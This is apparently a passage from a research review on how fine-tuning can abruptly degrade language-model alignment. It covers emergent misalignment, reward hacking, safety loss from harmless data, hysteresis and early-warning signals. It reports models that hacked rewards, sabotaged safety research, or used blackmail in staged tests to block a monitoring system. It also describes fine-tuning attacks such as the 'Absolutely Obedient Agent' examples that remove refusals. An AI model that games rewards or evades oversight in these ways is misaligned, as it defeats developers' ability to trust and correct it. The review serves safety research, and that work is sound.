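Schreiber and Goldstein followed the change across a wider range of models by fine-tuning 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, which determine chance details such as the order of the examples. Each run lasted about 40 steps, and they saved about eight checkpoints from it. A judge model scored the sentence endings from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared each checkpoint with a twin trained on secure code. Five models showed a statistically significant gap in at least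 one run. The table gives the last step without such a gap.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 24 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | no gap by the end | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | no gap by the end | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | no gap by the end | 32 |

In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, the gap stayed near zero until step 8, then widened sharply to about three points by the end. The change happened within roughly 32 steps, or about 4,000 examples. A company that fine-tuned this model on its own data and tested it only before and after would not have tested it while the gap was widening.

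By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the insecure coding it would ever learn, and the average over the seven affected runs was also 93%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned its task, and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping earlier. That may be good advice, but it depends on someone testing alignment at the intermediate checkpoints. A developer who watched only the task score would see it level off and could easily assume little was still changing.

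The steps in the table are probably later than the point where alignment starts to fall. With three answers to each of 240 prompts, a small gap would be hard to detect, so there may be one even where the difference isn't statistically significant. The comparison with a twin trained on secure code also leaves out any harm that secure code does. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that even secure-code training makes alignment somewhat worse, so a developer who compared each checkpoint with the original model might find an earlier or bigger fall.

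Truthfulness didn't change at the same time as alignment. Truthfulness got significantly worse in 13 runs and alignment in seven, but both got worse in only five. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness held until step 20, and in the other only until step 3, when the model had learned about 6% of the task. A developer therefore needs a separate q for each property, and testing one property reveals little about the others.

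### Misalignment from reward hacking

Few companies would deliberately train a product on insecure code. Bad examples are more likely to enter training through reward hacking, because the model produces them itself. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks during reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny (2026), who built an open version of the experiment, write in *Shallow Beliefs* that these models sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious actors, and that some of their reasoning was about harmful goals.

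Jose and Stastny gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that correct solutions would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. They trained the model for 24 steps, with five runs per condition. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, eight from long conversations in which another model plays an auditor and two from staged scenarios. In one scenario, the model can use blackmail to stop its developers installing a monitoring system, and in the other it can frame a colleague for breaking the law.

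Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, which it did almost every time by the end of training. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to hack. Runs where it did learn ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. The whole run lasted 24 steps, so the change must have taken fewer, and most developers would test a run this short only at the start and end.

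When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case, it hacked just as readily but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never hacked. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same thing, and call the method inoculation prompting. It may not always work, since another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. Still, two training runs that teach a model the same bad habit can differ in whether its alignment switches, and the only difference between the runs may be one sentence in the prompt.

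Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards it described hacking favorably, kept to this view in debates and under hostile prompting, and approved of its own hacked solutions. But after the same reinforcement learning, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and even the best of them was worse than every model that had not been trained on the documents. A tester who examined them before the reinforcement learning would have concluded that the new belief had taken hold, and might well have wrongly predicted that learning to hack would now do no wider harm.

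Bakman and colleagues deliberately built fragile models, whereas Jose and Stastny were trying to make theirs safer. The documents had already raised Jose and Stastny's model's score for misbehavior on the blackmail scenario before the reinforcement learning, but leaving that scenario out did not change the overall result.

### Harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave two models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the share of requests that got the most harmful kind of answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Another ordinary dataset, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect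 on both models. More passes through Alpaca did not necessarily increase the share of harmful answers further.

They also attacked the models on purpose, which took very little training. Five training steps on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50%. In a subtler attack, ten examples with no harmful content taught GPT-3.5 Turbo that it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 7.3% after three passes through the examples, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Someone who tested the model after the third pass would have found a modest problem that became very large within two more passes.

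Alpaca's effect is harder to explain than that of the ten examples. Studies of model weights suggest that safety depends on a small part of them. A model has billions of weights, so an adjustment meant to teach something unrelated should almost always miss that part. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept that the first adjustments may well miss it, but argue that later ones drift towards it.

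Suppose x is how far the weights have moved in the directions that matter for safety. Near the starting point, the damage is roughly proportional to x², much as the ground rises slowly at first when one walks away from the bottom of a valley. Training on an unrelated task doesn't initially push the weights in those directions. But the direction of adjustment changes as the weights move. If it turns towards the sensitive directions, x grows at a steadily increasing rate, in proportion to t², where t is the training time. If the early adjustments had already pointed in those directions, x would grow in proportion to t instead. Because the damage is proportional to x², growth of x as t² makes the damage grow as t⁴.

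Under the formula, doubling the training multiplies the damage by 16. If the formula held for a whole run, damage would take about 41% of the run to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of its final level, so four or five evenly spaced tests would catch it partway. Half of the final damage would come in the last 16% of the run, which might look like a sudden failure to someone who tested only occasionally. Springer and colleagues also describe the apparently sudden change as a smooth curve.

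Springer and colleagues prove this fourth-power growth only for early training, and only as a lower limit on the damage. For simplicity, they assume that the model starts out perfectly trained for safety. Their experiments test other parts of the theory and don't measure how damage grows over time, so the fourth-power growth remains a prediction. The prediction is about the probabilities the model gives to good answers, and a refusal rate could change more abruptly than those probabilities. They cite earlier work in which refusals fell sharply within five steps of harmless fine-tuning.

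They fine-tuned all the weights of two small models on harmless datasets and measured the harm at the end. A judge scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |

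Of all the datasets in the table, the hundred mathematics problems did the most damage to the Qwen model and the least to the Llama model. Training the Llama model on the same problems with LoRA left it unharmed, at 1.10. A developer who had tried this data only on the Llama model would have had good reason to call it safe.

### Gradual changes and weak replications

Some researchers who looked for a sharp change did not find one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models and Phi-4 on several kinds of bad data and compared the models' misalignment with their training loss on that data. In most cases, each halving of the loss added roughly the same amount of misalignment, with some fluctuations. Changing the learning rate schedule, which determines how large each adjustment is during training, made no meaningful difference to alignment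 at a given loss.

If that holds generally, someone who knows what the bad data is and how well the model has learned it can predict misalignment fairly well. The change could still be fast. Zhang and colleagues report that the loss sometimes dropped quickly and then levelled off, and a property that follows the loss smoothly would then change quickly too.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the internal transition that Turner and colleagues had reported, using the same kind of rank-1 adapter. At each step, they compared the adapter's position with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later to see whether it was moving in a straight line or turning. It turned sharply at about step 200, but misaligned answers did not rise at that point. In later rounds of training, it made many such turns, whether the model was getting better or worse.

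Rao and colleagues also found that differences in answer length had misled them. Training on a few examples of good financial advice had seemed to reverse the model's misalignment almost at once and to protect it against further training on bad advice. This effect largely disappeared once the good answers were no longer much longer than the bad ones. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, but they do not deny that it happens.

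Their criticism weakens the explanations for the quick change in behaviour more than the evidence that it happens. In their own runs, misaligned answers became much more common soon after training on risky advice began, but the expected sign did not appear in the weights. They worked with one base model and mostly one dataset, so Turner and colleagues could be right about their own models and wrong to expect the same sign elsewhere.

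In other replications, the effect is too small to show much about its timing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports three training runs on insecure code. The model gave no misaligned answers before this training. Across the three runs, 1.75% to 4.25% of answers were misaligned at step 180, and 2.25% to 5.25% at step 375. At step 375, all three uncertainty intervals include zero, and one extends to about 15%. These figures fit a jump before step 180 and a slow climb over the whole run about equally well.

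Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant effect in seven of their 12 models, and in three others the effect appeared in only one of two runs. Chance details of a run can therefore decide whether a property changes, so developers who repeat a training recipe that was safe last time have weaker evidence than they may think. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better alignment at the start tended to lose more of it, so a very good test result didn't protect them. The larger losses may only mean that some models are more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind, or that a model with a high score has further to fall.

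### How far this applies to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than those that leading companies sell. When the training data is insecure code, results from smaller models probably understate the risk in larger ones. Only models above 200 billion parameters showed the effect in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, and the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on their test, and the correlation rose to 0.90.

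Models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters can also become misaligned, so that size is not a general threshold. Rao and colleagues got clear misalignment from a 14-billion-parameter model using financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Chua and colleagues, who trained one 32-billion-parameter model on two kinds of bad data. Insecure code produced no misalignment, but dangerous medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 42%. Part of this difference may be trivial, since a model trained to give dangerous medical advice will do badly on questions about human safety even if it has learned nothing broader.

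Many of these studies used LoRA, which can give very different results from training all the weights. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had selected as likely to weaken safety. The harmfulness score was 1.18 with LoRA, which suggests almost no damage, but 3.70 when they trained all the weights.

Deliberately bad data probably makes the experiments' results worse than those of ordinary training. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking arises, objects that earlier demonstrations prompted models to hack or fine-tuned them on examples that were mostly hacks, which may not reflect how misalignment arises in real training. The same objection applies to Jose and Stastny's hints. Companies can also mix safety examples into their training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful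 answers after fine-tuning was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, though that was still more than three times the rate before fine-tuning.

The objection is weaker against some of the other results. Alpaca is an ordinary dataset, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were commercial models. Zhang and colleagues also tried real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. So bad intentions aren't necessary to cause misalignment, but we can't infer from this how often a large company's own training, with its mixed data and repeated safety training, has the same effect.

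### From these runs to a value of q

We can estimate q by applying the rule of succession to Schreiber and Goldstein's counts. Training on insecure code produced significant misalignment in seven of 24 runs, which gives 8/26, or about 31%. But the rate was higher for the three models above 200 billion parameters, at five of six runs, which gives 75%. The other nine models had two of 18, which gives 15%. A developer with a large model should presumably use the 75%, though it comes from three models, two of which are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. For training on reckless medical advice, the estimate is 13/14, or about 93%. Whether misalignment counts as significant also depends on how many prompts the tester uses, so these rates would change with a larger test.

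Harmless fine-tuning is closer to what developers do, but pooling the results across models can be misleading. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on three harmless datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning for each. If an average harmfulness score above 2 counts as a failure, the Qwen model failed in all six runs and the Llama model in none, so the pooled failure rate of 50% is not a good estimate for either model.

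These studies give rough rates for a few kinds of training on a few models. The rates are far above 0.17%, the point at which a possible switch begins to account for most of the expected failures. But they come from runs that researchers designed to produce the effect, or from much smaller models, so they don't give the value of q for the next training run at a large company. For that run, the studies show only that q can't be assumed to be zero.

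A developer can estimate q by dividing it into two parts, the probability that the run contains a known trigger and the probability that the property switches if it does. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the next round of reinforcement learning teaches the model to hack its rewards without anyone noticing, and a 90% chance that broader misalignment follows. Then q from this source alone is 1.8%, about ten times the 0.17% level. The 90% is a guess, though Jose and Stastny's runs make it a reasonable one for a model trained without an inoculation prompt. At 90%, the chance of unnoticed hacking would have to be below about 0.2% to bring q under 0.17%. Only the developer has the training records needed to estimate that chance, and it would have to search them for hacking that its own reward signals had scored as success.

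## Hysteresis and why the training route matters

The training records that help a developer estimate q also show what route the model took to its current training settings. Some physical systems have hysteresis, meaning that their state depends on the route they took to their current conditions, so two copies under identical conditions can be in different states. If neural networks behave the same way, a developer can't determine a model's state from its current training settings alone.

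### The magnet's loop

The magnet equation from the comparison with phase transitions is m = tanh((m + h)/T), where m is the magnetisation, h the outside field and T the temperature. At T = 0.5 with no field, the magnet can settle at m = 0.96 or at m = −0.96. Suppose the magnet starts in the upper state and someone slowly lowers the field until it points strongly down, then slowly raises it again.

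| Field | Magnetisation as the field falls | Magnetisation as the field rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | −0.93 |
| 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| −0.1 | 0.93 | −0.97 |
| −0.25 | 0.80 | −0.99 |
| −0.27 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

The magnet keeps pointing up long after the applied field has turned downward. At an applied field of −0.25, the other atoms still act on each atom like an upward field of 0.80, so the net field on each atom is 0.55 upward.

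To find where the upper state ends, we can rearrange the equation as h = T artanh(m) − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. On the upper branch, h is lowest when m² = 1 − T, which gives m = 0.71 and h = −0.266. Below that field there is no upward solution, so the magnetisation drops from about 0.71 to −0.99. Raising the field back to −0.25, or even removing it, doesn't reverse the drop. The magnetisation returns to the upper branch only when the upward field exceeds about 0.266.

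### Metastability

A state is metastable if it lasts even though a more stable one exists. Supercooled water is a familiar example. Clean, still water can stay liquid well below 0°C, and tiny droplets almost to −40°C. Freezing has to start from a small ice crystal, but most very small crystals melt again because forming their surface takes more energy than forming their interior releases. Once a crystal grows past a critical size, or someone drops in a piece of ice, the water freezes quickly. Water that had been liquid at −5°C then stays frozen at that temperature and melts only when it warms to 0°C. The rule that water is solid below 0°C therefore holds only for water that has had the time and opportunity to reach its more stable state.

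How long a metastable state lasts depends on chance and on the size of the system. At a field of −0.25, the upper state still exists, but random flips could carry the magnet over the barrier and out of it. The average wait grows roughly as e^(0.0047N) for N atoms, a factor of about 100 for 1,000 atoms and about 10²⁰ for 10,000, so the larger magnet would in practice stay in the upper state. *Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) reports similar behaviour in a simulated network of spiking neurons. When the researchers raised and lowered one setting, the network jumped from quiet to active at one value and back at another. With more noise or a smaller network, both states became short-lived and the network switched back and forth between them.

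### What a pass can hide

Suppose a magnet developer counts any magnetisation above 0.75 as a pass, and each round of further work lowers the field by 0.01. The magnet passes 26 rounds in a row. The rule of succession then gives a 1/28 chance, or about 3.6%, of a switch in the next round, but the switch is certain. The rule fails because the rounds aren't exchangeable, as each one moves the magnet closer to switching. The magnetisation fell from 0.96 to 0.77 over those rounds, which a list of passes doesn't record.

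After the failure in round 27, the developer would naturally undo the last change. This returns the field to −0.26, where the magnet passed one round earlier, but the magnetisation is still −0.99. Undoing all 27 rounds only brings the magnetisation to −0.96. Restoring the upper state would take another 27 rounds in the opposite direction.

A test result therefore applies to a particular model with a particular training history. A magnet that passes and a magnet that fails can both be at T = 0.5 with no field. Similarly, a recipe such as "200 steps on this data with this reward" may leave out what the model had learned before those steps. A complete record of the starting weights, the order of the data and every random choice would in principle determine the result, but a recipe usually includes much less.

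Unlike the owner of a magnet, developers can save a copy of the earlier state. Reloading a saved checkpoint restores the old weights exactly, so the old test results apply as much as they did before. Retraining with the old data and rewards produces a new model, which may not return to the old state. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, it put an earlier version back into service. If it had instead removed the new reward signal and kept training the April weights, it would have had a third model with no test results.

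Reloading earlier weights discards whatever the later training improved. Resuming training exactly as before also requires the optimizer's running averages, which aren't stored in the weights and determine how the optimizer makes its next adjustment.

### Two routes to the same setting

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find hysteresis in safety-related training. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. DPO's β setting affects how the training balances these preferences against staying close to the original model.

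Pollanen trained three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps. Fourteen short probes then tested logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to sycophancy. Each probe's score is a margin, which is positive if the model assigns more probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one, after adjusting for length.

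In Mistral-7B, the logic margin was negative at low and high β and positive only in a narrow band between them. It was −0.23 at β = 0.006, +0.16 at 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009, +0.15 at 0.012 and −0.44 at 0.05. A measure of how unevenly training proceeded fell by 37% between β = 0.008 and 0.009. In Qwen-1.5-7B the margins changed smoothly. In LLaMA-2-7B logic stayed poor throughout, though some other margins changed. DPO's own measure of success had a correlation of −0.91 with LLaMA's performance on logic, so a developer who used that measure to choose β would have tended to pick the models that were worst at logic.

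The band in Mistral is uncertain because the results vary with the random seed. Five runs at β = 0.006 with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.13 in the logic margin, nearly as large as the highest value in the band. Pollanen acknowledges that the margin's sign can change between seeds near the band's edges.

To test for hysteresis, Pollanen brought Mistral to β = 0.01 by two routes. One group of models trained at 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. The table shows averages over five seeds.

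| Probes | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Formatting | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The longer route gave worse results in all five seeds. A second statistical test that makes fewer assumptions gave p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value it can give with five pairs. The difference is therefore probably real, but its cause is unclear. The second group had twice as much training, and the experiment had no group that spent all 400 steps at 0.01. Such a group might have shown the same harm, since further fine-tuning often damages things it isn't aimed at. Pollanen thinks the extra steps make the result more striking, because more training ought to help.

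Pollanen also describes a higher β as stronger alignment pressure and warns against "over-alignment". But in the usual derivation of DPO, a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point, as Pollanen assumes in one of the proposed explanations. So the result is weak evidence about over-alignment, even if the training route did matter.

The experiment has further limits as evidence about safety. The logic score comes from three probes and the sycophancy score from two. Sycophancy is the measure closest to safety, and it is the one that wasn't significant. Its scores also varied widely. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored +1.25 in the single-run sweep but averaged −0.75 over the five seeds. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment on a larger scale, with a proper safety test and equal training on both routes.

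### Springs and traces

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare a fine-tuned model to a stretched spring because it tends to return to what it learned in pre-training, the long first stage on ordinary text. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, and derive that a little further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast. The result depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and they say this assumption needs testing.

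One experiment used three successive checkpoints from a fine-tuning run. It trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backward), then compared the training losses. Backward training gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to about 30% (0.2268 against 0.3229). This fits the idea that going back is easier, though the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been more predictable text.

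In another experiment, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training, which suggests that scale may not make safety training more durable.

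A perfect spring has no hysteresis, because its length depends only on the present force. If the safety score captured everything relevant about these models, a safer model could never end up scoring below a less safe one that received the same unsafe examples. On its way down, it would reach the other model's score, and from then on the two would behave alike. When a safer model does end up lower, something the score doesn't measure must affect how the models change.

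Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to identify what that is. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token, their formula for the effect of one small training step of size η is

change in S ≈ η × S(1 − S) × [D − S·A + (1 − S)·B]

D measures how much more the training data resembles the model's aligned answers than its unaligned ones. A and B measure how concentrated the aligned and unaligned answers are, and each equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer of that kind. Suppose S is 0.9, B is 0.1 and the training data has nothing to do with safety, so D is 0. If the model always refuses in the same words, A is 1 and the bracket is −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals, A is 0.1 and the bracket is −0.08. Both models have the same score, but the first loses safety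 about 11 times as fast.

They checked this by training models on safe answers with four levels of variety, from a single stock refusal to refusals in ten different styles. Starting from the same safety rate, models with less varied refusals lost safety faster, even when the new data was Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The formula assumes small steps and a fairly stable relationship between what a model learns from one example and how it answers another. Huang and colleagues say they don't know whether it holds at industrial scale.

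The main experiment had three stages, with 8,192 examples available for each. The researchers trained a model on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate returned to where it began, and then on the safe answers again. The safety rate fell quickly in the second stage, however long the first had lasted. In the third stage, models relearned safety faster if their first stage had been longer. All of them started the third stage within half a percentage point of the original safety rate, so an ordinary safety test could not have distinguished them.

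Huang and colleagues found a difference with a more sensitive measurement. At the end of the second stage, they measured how much probability Gemma-2-2B gave to the safe answers from the first stage. Averaged over three seeds, the typical probability per token was 25% for a model that had never trained on those answers, 32% for one that had trained on them for 128 steps and 35% for one that had trained for 1,024. This shows that a model can return to its old behaviour while still differing from its old state, though some of the increase may come from familiarity with the style of the answers.

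The same thing happens in the harmful direction, which matters more for q. Huang and colleagues also trained models on bad advice until they showed emergent misalignment, then on good advice until they returned to their original score, and then on bad advice again. Models that had been misaligned for longer became misaligned again faster. Such a model might score the same as one that had never been misaligned, but its q would be higher if the next round of training contained anything similar to the bad advice.

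### Training misalignment away

Emergent misalignment is easy to remove, at least in small models. Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on good advice greatly reduced it. Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, reproduced the effect in small open models using dangerous medical advice. They then fine-tuned the misaligned models on optimistic opinions about the future of AI, and report that models can return to their original levels of alignment.

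Easy recovery helps a developer who notices the problem. It also means misalignment doesn't behave much like the magnet's lower state, which survives a fairly strong push the other way. But Huang and colleagues' evidence on misalignment comes from only 44 test prompts, and they warn that a few steps of training on bad advice are enough to bring the behaviour back. A model that recovers easily may still need retesting after every later round of training.

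Recovery is harder when the harmful behaviour was the aim of the training. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to answer harmful questions, then tried six methods of making two of them safe again. Further training only partly restored safety, and the method that usually worked best reduced one model's general ability. When a model had resisted the original attack, safety training sometimes made it less safe. Repeated rounds of attack and repair left lasting effects and made further attacks and repairs harder. Perhaps emergent misalignment is easier to remove because it is a side effect and most of the behaviour was never in the training data.

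### Hysteresis or only path dependence

These studies show path dependence, meaning that a model's history affects how it behaves or how it will change. Hysteresis in the physical sense also requires that both states persist while the setting stays the same, and that the gap between the two routes remains however slowly someone changes the setting. A cup of tea carried from a hot room to a cool one is warmer at first than a cup that was there all along, but this is only a lag, because both cups will be the same temperature in an hour.

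Training can produce real hysteresis, as a very small example shows. Take a network with three weights in a row, all equal to w, so that it multiplies its input by w³. Train it to reproduce the input, with a penalty of strength λ on the size of the weights. The loss for an input of 1 is

(1 − w³)² + 3λw²

The loss has a minimum away from zero only if λ = w(1 − w³) has a solution, which requires λ to be no more than about 0.47. As λ rises slowly from zero to this limit, the network's output shrinks from 1 to 0.25, and it drops to zero once λ passes the limit. If λ then falls again, the output stays at zero, because near w = 0 the penalty on a small increase in w outweighs the improvement in accuracy. With only two weights, the output shrinks smoothly to zero as λ rises to 1, and when λ falls, any slight disturbance is enough for the output to recover along the same path.

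Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found the same contrast in small networks. They raised the penalty in steps, starting each model from the weights of the previous one. The error rose smoothly in networks with one hidden layer and jumped in networks with two.

Noise can eliminate a hysteresis loop that theory predicts, as it can in a magnet. In the three-weight network, the barrier that keeps w at zero is about λ³ high. At λ = 0.01, this is only a millionth of the loss, and the ordinary randomness of training would probably carry the network over it.

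At least one experiment looked for hysteresis in training and found none. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) describes small networks that reconstruct images of flames. Halfway through training, the researchers changed the weight of one term in the loss to the same final value for two groups of networks. One group had started with a weight 100 times lower, and the other with a weight 100 times higher. Both groups soon followed the same path as networks trained at the final value throughout. The task and the networks have little in common with a chatbot, but approaching a value from both sides is a good way to test for hysteresis.

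How long a change lasts may depend on when in training it happens. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which temporarily corrupting the training data did permanent damage early in training but reversible damage later. Fine-tuning comes late, which might help explain why emergent misalignment goes away so easily.

To test a safety property for hysteresis, a researcher could fine-tune a model on harmless data, raise the share of risky financial advice step by step from 0% to 10%, and then lower it back to 0% without resetting the weights. At each step, the researcher would train on fresh examples until the rate of misaligned answers stopped changing. The researcher would then repeat the whole experiment with ten times as much training at each step. If the rates on the way up and on the way down now matched, the model had only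 been slow to respond, but a remaining gap would be good evidence of hysteresis.

The researcher would also need comparison runs that stay at one share throughout, to separate the effect of the route from the effect of more training. Pollanen's experiment lacked this control. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) describes a similar procedure on a network whose weights were held fixed at their values from three chosen points in training. The researchers took an external field up, down and back to zero in small steps, at several speeds, from 10 updates at each value to 1,000 or more. Doing this with a language model would take more computation, because each update is a training step and each point needs enough test prompts to measure a low failure rate.

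The answer would affect what a developer should do after a failed test. A model that is only lagging will recover if training continues at the old settings for long enough, but one with real hysteresis will not. Until someone runs the experiment, reloading the last checkpoint that passed is safer than continuing to train.

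## Whether a coming switch can be seen beforehand

A developer who knew that a switch was close could stop training, or at least save a checkpoint first. Ecologists and climate scientists have spent decades looking for warnings of sudden change in lakes, drylands and the climate. The sign they use most is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears some transitions.

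### Slower recovery

Suppose x is the distance of some measurement from its usual value. At each step a fraction a of that distance remains, and chance adds a new disturbance:

x(next) = a × x(now) + noise

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. The closer a is to 1, the longer each disturbance lasts, so disturbances add up and x moves further from its usual value. The variance of x settles at the noise variance divided by (1 − a²).

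| a | Steps for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance of x ÷ variance of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The correlation between each measurement and the next, called the autocorrelation, equals a. An observer who knows nothing about the mechanism can therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation in the record as signs of a coming switch.

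The magnet that passed 26 rounds and flipped in the next would have shown both signs, so a tester who tracked its fluctuations would have had some warning. Suppose its magnetisation m moves at each step to tanh((m + h)/T), plus a little noise. Then a is (1 − m²)/T at the steady value of m. At T = 0.5, a rises from 0.17 with no field to 0.82 in round 26, and the variance nearly triples. The upper state disappears exactly where a reaches 1.

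Scheffer and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), argued that the same signs should appear before sudden changes in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. If this also held for AI models, a developer could watch for these signs without knowing what was about to switch inside the model.

### When the sign fails

Random fluctuations can push a system out of its old state while that state is still stable. At a field of −0.1 the magnet's a is only 0.27, yet a large enough run of random flips would still reverse it. In *Tipping points: early warning and wishful thinking* (2010), Ditlevsen and Johnsen did not find the signs of slowing down in an ice-core record of abrupt warmings during the last ice age. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably set off the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict. Grokking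 may be similar. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes it to this kind of jump, which can happen without any slowing down beforehand.

The sign also fails when the control parameter changes too fast. If someone lowered the magnet's field from 0 to −0.27 in one step, the magnet would flip even though every earlier measurement had given a reassuring a of 0.17. A developer who adds a new reward signal or dataset between rounds is doing something like this.

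Even when the parameter changes slowly, estimating autocorrelation takes many measurements. The standard error is about √((1 − a²)/n), where a is the true autocorrelation and n is the number of measurements. With the 15 checkpoints per model that Olsson and colleagues had for induction heads, the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 0.7 when the true value is 0.5.

Rising variance can also be a false alarm, since it can result merely from more noise, for instance because the developer switched to smaller batches of data. In a 2012 paper on early warnings and the prosecutor's fallacy, Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could change state purely by chance, and picked out the ones that did. The usual warning signs appeared in these more often than they should have, although the systems had not been losing stability. Researchers who test a warning sign only on systems known to have switched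 will therefore tend to overestimate its reliability.

The rarer switches are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose q is 1% before a round of training, and a warning signal catches 80% of coming switches but also goes off in 5% of the rounds without one. After an alarm, the chance of a switch is about 14%, so most alarms are false. If there is no alarm, q falls from 1% to about 0.21%, which is still above the 0.17% in the earlier example.

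An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) uses signs of slowing down to decide how far to trust a prediction, rather than to warn of a transition. A developer could likewise treat an alarm as a reason to stop relying on the earlier passed evaluation and test the model again. Retesting may take only 30 prompts if the switched state is easy to detect.

Attempts to predict abrupt changes in other fields have a mixed record. *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly high rate of success across ecology, climate, medicine and the social sciences, but adds that variance and autocorrelation are not always reliable warning signs before phase transitions. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) cites a study that found early warning signals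 of limited use on real lake data.

Dylewsky and colleagues tried to do better by training neural networks to recognise a coming transition. They simulated three systems: a model of dryland vegetation, the more abstract stochastic Ginzburg-Landau model, and a magnet on a grid. Each simulation that included a transition stopped up to 400 time steps before it. They calculated 14 statistics from the simulations, including variance and measures of spatial pattern, and trained the networks on them. They scored the networks with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of transitions caught. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

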